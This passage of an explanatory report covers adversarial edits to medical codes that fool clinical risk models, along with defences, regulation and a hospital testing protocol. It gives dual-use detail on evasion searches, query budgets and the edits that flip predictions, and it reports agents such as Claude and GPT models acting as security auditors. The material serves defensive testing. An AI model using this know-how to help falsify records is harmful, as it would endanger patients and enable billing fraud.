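The autoencoders were meant to solve this problem, and on X-rays they did work against a new attack. But on health records, the older method beat both. Even the autoencoders' results there may overstate how well they work, because the final step, which sets how large an error must be to count as suspicious, was trained on edited records as well as clean ones.

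### How many alarms would be false

The table shows how a detector with 77% accuracy would perform on 100,000 records, 100 of them edited. It assumes that the detector catches 77% of edited records (its sensitivity) and passes 77% of clean ones (its specificity), because accuracy alone doesn't give either rate. The table also includes RADAR for comparison, with 90% of edited records caught and 5% of clean ones flagged.

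| | SHAP detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Edited records caught | 77 | 90 |
| Clean records flagged | 22,977 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| False alarms for each real one | 298 | 56 |

No hospital could investigate 23,000 records to find 77 edited ones. For half its alarms to be correct, the SHAP detector could wrongly flag only 77 of the 99,900 clean records, or about one in 1,300.

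The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If a clinic edited one record in ten, about 27% of the SHAP detector's alarms there would be real. A detector might therefore help investigators who already suspect a clinic choose which files to read first, even if it is useless for screening every patient.

### When the explanation is the target

An attacker can also change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi, Lou and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on RETAIN, a model whose attention weights show how much each measurement contributed to the score. The attack made small changes to a patient's readings so that the explanation resembled one for a different patient. A doctor who saw that explanation might dismiss a correct warning because the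 reasons made no sense, or treat the wrong problem.

The data were again Sun and colleagues' MIMIC-III measurements. RADAR caught every ordinary attack on RETAIN but far fewer of these attacks, which is unsurprising, since two of its three tests check for signs of a changed prediction. If small edits can change an explanation this freely, a normal-looking explanation is weak evidence that a record is genuine, which is a problem for detectors that rely on explanations.

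As a defence, Razmi and colleagues passed each record through an autoencoder and explained the rebuilt version instead of the original. They compared this with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to a record many times and averages the explanations. On 100 samples, the autoencoder kept explanations closer to the originals than SmoothGrad did on all three measures. The edits were few and large, so an autoencoder could smooth them out.

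Smoothing the readings could also remove real findings. A sudden change in one reading may be an edit or the first sign that a patient is getting worse. In a coded record, the equivalent mistake would be to drop a rare diagnosis because few other patients have it.

### Training the model on edited records

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself harder to fool. The developer edits records to fool the current model, labels each edited record with the patient's original outcome, and trains the model to predict those outcomes. The developer then attacks the new version and repeats the process. According to the 2025 review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, this is the most widely used defence for tabular data.

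*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) explains that adversarial training methods for images don't transfer directly to categorical data, because they create training examples by following gradients through continuous inputs. The alternative of searching through codes takes a lot of computation. At 940 queries per patient, running PWWS on the roughly 10,500 heart failure patients outside the MedAttacker test set would take almost ten million queries for a single round.

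A more serious problem is that adversarial training on codes assumes the original outcome is still right for the edited record. If the edit swaps back pain for neck pain, the assumption is reasonable. If it adds a heart attack, as SurvAttack often did, the model learns that a heart attack makes no difference to risk and will underestimate the risk of patients who have had one. The method therefore needs a list of edits that preserve risk, which nobody has published.

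Adversarial training has varied effects on how well models perform on unedited data. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that it rarely restores a model's original performance and often lowers accuracy. But *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) found that it slightly improved the performance on unedited data of a program that sorts biomedical papers by type.

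Even a small loss of accuracy on clean records can outweigh the benefit of adversarial training if attacks are rare. Suppose the training cuts the attack success rate from 23% to 10% but lowers accuracy on clean records from 90% to 88%. If a share p of records is attacked, the original model's accuracy is 90% − 23% × p and the new model's is 88% − 10% × p. The new model is more accurate only if p is above about 15%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and omits a likely benefit of the training. A model that ignores harmless swaps should also perform better when two coders describe the same condition differently, which probably happens much more often than attacks.

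Many hospitals use boosted trees rather than neural networks, and the usual form of adversarial training doesn't work on trees. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, trained a neural network to represent each category by numbers that make attacks harder, then gave those numbers to boosted trees and random forests. The trees became more robust without adversarial training of their own and kept their high accuracy. The same approach might suit medical codes, though a vocabulary of 8,692 codes would be a demanding test.

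Newer models still need a defence. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested models pretrained to make predictions from tables. These models generally beat older ones on clean data but were not robust to attack. They take labelled examples as input each time they make a prediction, so the paper also proposes a defence that includes attacked examples among them, without changing the model's parameters.

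### Guarantees against a fixed number of edits

A model that survives one attack may fail against a better one. Certification avoids this by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. The usual method is randomized smoothing, and one version suits codes because it works by deletion:

1. Delete each code in the record at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Run the model on whatever is left.
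3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the majority prediction.

Suppose the probability of deletion is 90% and an attacker replaces five codes. All five replacements disappear in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the samples, and what remains is then the same as it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore affect at most 41% of the samples. If 95% of samples from the original record give "high risk", at least 54% of those from the edited record must too, so the majority prediction can't change. In general,

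vote share after r replacements ≥ original vote share − (1 − pʳ)

where p is the probability of deletion. With six replacements the lower limit falls to 48%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved this method by deleting a larger share of longer texts. On four text tasks, it covered over 50% more edits on average than earlier methods, with little or no further loss of accuracy. It used 5,000 samples per text, which would take about one second with XGBoost but 25 minutes with Mistral-7B at the speeds reported for MIMIC-IV.

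The drawback of this guarantee is that the model has to work from a small part of the record. Deleting 90% of a record with 164 codes leaves about 16. While a long film review may repeat its opinion in many sentences, a patient's record may mention a crucial diagnosis only once, so the deletion could remove it entirely.

The guarantee also covers edits that should change the prediction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for whether the meaning has changed. If no five replacements can move a patient from "low risk" to "high risk", then replacing five minor complaints with five grave diagnoses can't either, which is a fault in a risk model. A useful guarantee would cover only edits that preserve risk, so it would need the same list as adversarial training.

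When a record combines codes and measurements, separate guarantees for the two kinds of data can't simply be added together, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the prediction. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They derive a joint guarantee and test it on images with text and on a table of mixed data, but not on health records.

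Attempts to certify other models show that the method can easily fail in practice. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that boosted trees not trained on noisy data were unstable under any noise, so the smoothed models mostly gave no answer. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tried certification on clinical notes and succeeded for 5 of 20 examples with a large language model. It could not have succeeded with BERT, because it used only 100 samples per note. The test required strong statistical evidence that at least 99% of samples agreed, which takes at least 528 samples even if all of them agree.

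### Coarser inputs and outputs

A developer can block some edits by merging codes into broader categories. If a model received Clinical Classifications Software categories instead of individual codes, MedAttacker's success rate would be zero, because it only swaps codes within the same category. An attacker could still add codes or swap between categories, but those edits are more likely to look wrong to a doctor or to change the patient's real risk.

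Merging also discards information, such as the difference between hepatitis A and hepatitis C. The effect on predictions is easy to measure, and merging may even improve them when record-keeping changes. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), a random forest trained on older intensive-care records predicted death less well after the hospital changed its record system, and its AUC fell by 0.29. When the researchers grouped the raw features into clinical concepts chosen by experts, it fell by only 0.06. The study examined an ordinary change in record-keeping, not an attack, but it suggests that models can depend on details of coding that have little to do with the patient.

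A model can also show a label instead of a score. This would stop MedAttacker and PWWS in their published forms, but other attacks need only the label. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) used two of them successfully on tables of network traffic. In their ordinary form, these attacks produced obviously invalid data. The entries for one feature should have added up to 1, but some values reached 247,739, which a simple validity check would catch. Versions that followed the rules of the data avoided such errors and took little extra time, so validity checks mainly stop careless attackers.

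A related defence adds check values to the data. The 2025 review describes a method that computes extra yes-or-no columns from the existing ones, so changing a feature without updating the matching column reveals the edit. For a medical record, the software would have to compute the check values when a doctor first entered the codes and store them where an attacker couldn't change them. If it computed them just before making a prediction, they would match the edited codes.

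### Controlling who edits and checking what they wrote

Ye and colleagues tested no defences, but they recommend restricting who can see patients' records. That would make it harder for an outsider to plan an attack, though doctors and coders need to read records to do their jobs. It would be more useful to stop people who can edit codes from testing how each edit changes the risk score.

Scoring on a fixed schedule would limit an attacker's queries without hiding anything. If a hospital recalculated each score once a night, an attacker using the live system would need more than four months to make the 136 queries for a saliency ranking, and over two and a half years to make the 940 for PWWS. Nightly scores are frequent enough for predicting heart failure within six months, but not for a patient in intensive care, where a limit on queries per patient would be more practical. Neither measure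 would stop someone with a private copy of the model.

Audit logs can expose a search on the live system and show when a diagnosis was added. A hospital could calculate a second score that ignores codes added or changed long after the visit, and have someone review any patient whose two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This would flag late additions like those alleged in the Florida settlement, but also many honest corrections.

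The most direct check is to compare the codes with the notes, test results and prescriptions behind them. This works however the attacker chose the edits, even if they never queried the hospital's system. In the MedAttacker example, the notes from visit 2 would presumably describe alcohol abuse, not dependence in remission. Checking all 164 codes in an average record would take too long, but the model's saliency scores could narrow the search to the few codes that most affect each prediction. A reviewer would also have to look for conditions in the notes that have no matching code, since an attacker may have removed it.

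This check fails if the attacker has also altered the notes. Showing that a diagnosis is false then requires evidence outside the attacker's control, such as records from a pharmacy or another hospital.

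## What should a hospital test before it deploys a model?

A hospital should first check that the model works on the hospital's own patients. It should then measure how much the predictions change when codes are missing, wrong or deliberately edited. It can do both on a copy of the model, using past patients whose outcomes it knows. No American rule appears to require tests with edited codes, and the robustness checks that researchers run on clinical models often change numerical values instead of codes.

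### What developers test now

Lunde (2026) looked for evidence on the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

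The search covered a public trial registry and a publication database, so it would miss tests that a manufacturer kept private. It also left out risk scores that the FDA never reviews. Even so, a hospital can't take FDA clearance as proof that a device helps patients.

Some researchers do include a robustness check when they develop a model. Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, used the records of 1,006 adults whom a Moscow hospital network had treated for COVID-19. Their models predicted who would still have symptoms about six months later, and they attacked the best one, a neural network, in two ways:

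- **Fast gradient sign method (FGSM):** compute the gradient once, then move every input by 0.1 in the direction that increases the model's error.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD):** take 20 steps of 0.01, computing a new gradient each time, with a limit of 0.3 on the total change to any input.

The average AUC fell from 0.589 to 0.503 with FGSM and to 0.536 with PGD. This is odd because PGD should be the stronger attack. PGD took twenty steps of 0.01, which add up to 0.2. That is too little to reach its own limit unless it started from a random point, but it is still twice what FGSM was allowed. Either PGD was not working well or the difference is noise. The model was also barely better than guessing before the attacks, so it had little accuracy to lose.

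The check is even less informative about codes. Krivonosov and colleagues describe the changes as mimicking noise in laboratory measurements, but their model used no laboratory results. Its inputs were age, smoking and existing conditions, most of which are yes-or-no entries. Changing such an entry by 0.1 produces a value that no real record contains, and the change would disappear if the software rounded the entry to a whole number. A real mistake would turn a 0 into a 1, a change ten times the size of the FGSM change, and the check did not include any changes that large.

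### What the rules require in late 2026

Editing medical codes to deceive a model is a form of model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs so that a model gets them wrong. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices lists model evasion among the security threats that manufacturers should consider. But FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft sets no test for edited medical codes.

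Many risk models are not legally medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists one criterion as not analysing medical images or signals, which a model that reads only codes easily meets. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes another, that the software's purpose must include letting health professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

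A regression with a short list of weights probably meets the review criterion, but a neural network that reads thousands of codes may not. Time-critical use can also bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, so the FDA is more likely to regulate a sepsis alert than a yearly heart failure score.

The FDA revised its decision-support guidance in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the new version doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, so a hospital would need to look elsewhere for advice on attacks against models. The day after the revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

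The Cures Act also excludes software that processes claims or determines eligibility for benefits. Providers have the clearest financial reason to manipulate models used for these purposes.

Another set of rules covers the record software itself. Since January 2025, federally certified software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it supplies. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says they include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. In October 2026, ONC, the federal office in charge, issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026.

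According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened these labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the labels were really read by the hospital staff who buy and oversee the tools. That objection is convincing, because a purchasing committee needs this information and has more time to read it than a nurse on a night shift. But the facts Nonalgorithmic describes don't include the results of any attack, so a hospital with the full label would still have had to run its own test.

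The most explicit rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their outputs. It lists "adversarial examples or model evasion" among the attacks to address where appropriate. A risk model is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or if it is meant to triage emergency patients or price health insurance. Many other models fall outside this category. The reference to unauthorized third parties also fits an intruder better than a doctor who is entitled to edit the record.

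The Act's original text applied Article 15 to emergency triage and insurance pricing from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. Anyone buying a model in Europe should check which date now applies to it.

### Setting up a test

No published protocol covers testing with edited codes from start to finish, but the studies so far support a fairly specific one. The hospital needs a copy of the whole system, including any software that merges codes or discards unfamiliar ones, because these steps determine which edits reach the model. A vendor may not allow thousands of queries, so the purchase contract could require a test copy that returns scores. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in the same contract.

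The hospital should test the model on patients whose records the developer did not use for training. Before editing any codes, it should set the model's risk threshold and count the correct predictions separately for sick and healthy patients. It should also decide at this stage which results would stop the deployment, because no regulator or research group has set a pass mark, and a hospital that has already seen the results may be tempted to choose a lenient one.

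A hypothetical hospital has 5,000 past patients, of whom 500 developed heart failure within a year. Its model correctly flags 350 of the 500 and wrongly flags 550 of the other 4,500. Changes to the records can therefore overturn up to 350 correct warnings and 3,950 correct all-clears.

### Random edits and ordinary mistakes

The hospital should first test random edits, using the same edit limit and lists of substitutes as the later search for edits that change predictions. In the MedAttacker experiments, random edits changed only about 1% of predictions. If they change many more at this hospital, the model is unstable, and the developer should fix it before the search begins. Another quick check is to shuffle the codes within each visit, which should never change a prediction.

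The next step is to imitate accidental coding errors. Published error rates give a rough idea of how common these errors are. In a 2012 review of British studies, Burns and colleagues found a median accuracy of 83% for hospital discharge codes. For the main diagnosis, it was 96% in the more recent studies.

Coders confuse some codes far more often than others, so a hospital should not use these figures to swap 17% of the codes at random. It can measure its own errors by having two coders independently code the same 200 visits from the notes. If one coder chose 491.8 in 15% of the cases where the other chose 496, the test should change 496 to 491.8 in 15% of the cases where 496 appears.

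The hospital can also use the list of disagreements as a source of test edits. Both coders were describing the same patient, so swapping one coder's code for the other's is close to a risk-preserving edit. Some disagreements will be plain mistakes, so a clinician should remove any pair of codes that clearly describe different illnesses. This is probably the easiest way for a hospital to make a list of such edits.

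The hospital should test separately how the model handles missing codes. It can easily delete 5%, 10% and 20% of codes at random, but in real records, related codes go missing together. For example, a patient may have seen a cardiologist at another hospital, or a pharmacy's data may have failed to arrive. The hospital should therefore also try deleting whole visits, all the codes from one clinic and all the drug codes, and see which deletion worsens the model's predictions most.

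A change to the coding system can make a model miss a diagnosis in every new record. In October 2021, the United States replaced M54.5, its ICD-10 code for low back pain, with three more specific codes. A model with a fixed list of codes from before that date would miss new cases of low back pain until someone updated the list. Back pain matters little for predicting heart failure, but a more important code could be replaced in the same way. To test for this, the hospital can convert old records to the latest version of the codes, count the codes the model no longer recognizes, and score the patients again.

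### Searching for damaging edits

The hospital can now search for the code edits that do the most harm. It should repeat the search with limits of one, three, five and ten edits, because testing only one limit doesn't show how quickly the harm grows as more edits are allowed. It should look especially closely at the one-edit results, since a single wrong code could easily be an accident.

The limit on queries should match the attackers the hospital is worried about:

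| Queries per patient | Attacker | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Someone using the live system under a strict limit | Codes in random order, with the best substitute for each |
| 1,000 | Someone using the live system under a loose limit | Saliency ranking or PWWS |
| Unlimited | A provider or insider with a copy of the model | Full greedy search, random restarts, and gradients if the model has them |

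A patient counts as vulnerable if any search changes their prediction while staying within the limits. Relying on one method could make the model look safer than it is, as the gradient search did with Wang and colleagues' less smooth network. The hospital should report swaps, removals and additions separately, because adding a serious diagnosis is more likely to change the patient's real risk. It should also count how often each substitution succeeds. If one pair of codes accounts for a large share of the changed predictions, merging those codes may fix much of the problem.

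The computing time depends on the model. PWWS would need about 4.7 million queries for 5,000 records of the length in the MedAttacker data. At the speeds that Gupta and colleagues measured, this would take about 16 minutes with XGBoost and about 16 days with their language model. A hospital using the language model could instead test a random sample of 300 patients in about a day.

Here are the results for the invented hospital:

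| Change to the records | Correct warnings lost (of 350) | New false alarms (of 3,950) |
|---|---|---|
| Five random swaps | 4 | 38 |
| Coding mistakes at the hospital's own rate | 11 | 75 |
| New version of the codes, without an update to the model | 45 | 12 |
| One searched swap | 28 | 90 |
| Five searched swaps, up to 1,000 queries | 105 | 395 |

Five code swaps chosen by a search change 500 of the 5,000 predictions, an attack success rate of 10%. These changes remove 30% of the correct warnings, which is the result that matters most to the clinic, and the success rate doesn't show it.

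### Asking clinicians about a sample

Some of those 105 lost warnings may be correct responses to an edited record that describes a healthier patient. To estimate how many, the hospital can randomly sample 60 of them and have at least two clinicians judge the risk from the original and edited versions of each record, using the blind comparison described earlier.

Clinicians will disagree about a patient's risk even when the record is unedited, so the hospital needs to measure that disagreement first. An edit counts as risk-preserving only if the risk estimates for the original and edited records are about as close as two clinicians' estimates for the same version. The clinicians should also mark any record that looks wrong to them.

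Suppose they judge that 24 of the 60 edits (40%) left the risk about the same. The best estimate is then that 42 of the 105 lost warnings are errors by the model. With a sample of 60, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true number could be from 29 to 55. The hospital should do the same for a sample of the new false alarms.

The hospital needs a better model to address the 42 and better control over who can edit records to address the other 63, which still matter for security.

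### Who is affected, and what happens to them

Averages can hide groups of patients who are much easier to attack. In the invented hospital, 120 of the 350 correctly flagged patients have scores between 0.5 (the threshold) and 0.6. Five code swaps found by a search remove the warning for 72 of them (60%), compared with 33 of the 230 who have higher scores (14%). The hospital could ask a nurse to review everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.6, whether or not it suspects an attack.

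The hospital should also compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and length of record. A swap replaces a larger share of a short record, so new patients may be more vulnerable. Suppose 50 of the flagged patients have fewer than 20 codes, and 25 of them (50%) lose their warning, compared with 27% of the other flagged patients. With only 50 patients in the group, the margin of error on the 50% is about 14 percentage points either way. The hospital may need to test extra patients from small groups before it can draw conclusions about them.

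The hospital should run the test through its actual procedure, including any limit on staff time, because a changed prediction harms a patient only if it changes what someone does. If 40% of the 42 patients who wrongly lost a warning already see a cardiologist, about 25 would miss a call they needed. An edit can also matter when the "high risk" label stays the same. If the nurses have time to call only the 300 patients with the highest scores, a patient whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.60 may no longer get a call.

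Human review can also change the result. Medicare is piloting AI-assisted decisions on whether to approve some treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved, although nobody is known to have edited those records. A hospital could give its own reviewers a mixture of edited and unedited cases and count how often they correct the model's errors.

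### Whether an AI agent could run the test

Few hospitals employ someone who can program these attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do a similar job. Each agent received a clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions. Within 40 commands, it had to write and run the code for four tests, combine the results into one score and save a report.

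The four tests measured how far the AUC fell under the FGSM attack, whether an attacker could tell which patients were in the training data, how well the predicted probabilities matched real outcomes, and how many small steps it took to move a patient across the threshold. Three of the six models were trained on breast cancer samples and three on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV. Each agent did 18 runs, auditing every model three times.

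| Agent | Successful runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could audit all six models in about 25 minutes. Even with no failures in 18 runs, the true failure rate could be up to about 18%, and the runs only repeated six tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about newer agents.

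In one of those failures, GPT-4o measured all four components correctly but combined them wrongly, reporting a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. Eniolade could spot the error because he had the right answer, which a hospital auditing a new model would not have. A sensible precaution is to first have the agent audit a model whose results are already known.

The instructions included the steps of every attack, so the agents' success is good evidence that they can follow a detailed specification, but not that the audit measures what a hospital needs to know. The intensive-care models used eight inputs, such as heart rate, age and sex, and none of the attacks changed a medical code. The composite score and its weights come from a companion preprint by Eniolade, and no independent group has validated them.

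A useless model can also get the scheme's best rating. A model that gives every patient the same probability, equal to the average risk, would score close to 100, well above the required 80. FGSM can't lower its AUC, an attacker can't use its predictions to learn who was in the training data, its probabilities match the average outcome, and no number of attack steps changes its prediction.

A high score on a single component can also mislead. The two boosted-tree models got perfect scores for resisting FGSM. That attack needs gradients, which trees don't have, so the agents used gradients from a simple regression fitted to the same data. Eniolade acknowledges that the trees may have been robust, or that the regression's gradients may not have worked against them.

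A hospital could still use the same approach with a better specification, such as the code-edit test above. It would have to control where patient data goes, because an agent run through an outside company's service sends that company all the output of its commands. The hospital could avoid this by using invented records or by running the agent inside its own network.

### Whether other checks should come first

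A hospital has strong reason to spend scarce staff time on external validation, which tests a model on patients from a new hospital, and on monitoring for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and record-keeping change. Poor performance at new hospitals and drift are both known to affect models in use. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of record software, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Even without an attack, the alert's AUC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

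The invented hospital also loses more correct warnings to the new version of the codes than it would to attacks. With the new version, it loses 45 correct warnings in every 5,000 patients. If someone attacked one record in 1,000 with five searched swaps, the hospital would lose 0.042 correct warnings per 5,000 patients to the model's own errors, or about one per 120,000 patients. Even if someone attacked one record in ten, it would lose only about four per 5,000.

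The post-COVID study also supports testing how well a model predicts before testing how it responds to attacks. Its model had an AUC of 0.589, which is too low for use regardless of how the model responds to an attack.

Validation on ordinary records may not reveal this weakness. Those records contain few of the rare code combinations that an attacker would search for, so a model can pass validation at ten hospitals and still change its prediction after one harmless code swap. Past records also date from before the model affected anyone's income. Once a score determines who gets paid, people have a reason to change the codes it uses, as the Medicare Advantage cases suggest.

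Much of this work overlaps with testing for accidental errors, which also uses the copy of the model, the past patients and the list of coders' disagreements. Adding a search takes little extra time if the model is fast. NIST recommends ongoing testing or monitoring of AI systems after deployment, and the hospital could repeat all the tests whenever the model or the codes change. From the end of December 2026, it can't count on federal certification to make the developer do this.

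Most hospitals should probably start with external validation, then test the model against accidental errors and coding changes, and then search for damaging edits to the codes. A model that is inaccurate on the hospital's own patients should not go past external validation. The order should change for a model that controls payments or approvals, because the people who enter the codes can gain from a wrong score. The hospital should search for damaging edits before such a model makes its first decision.
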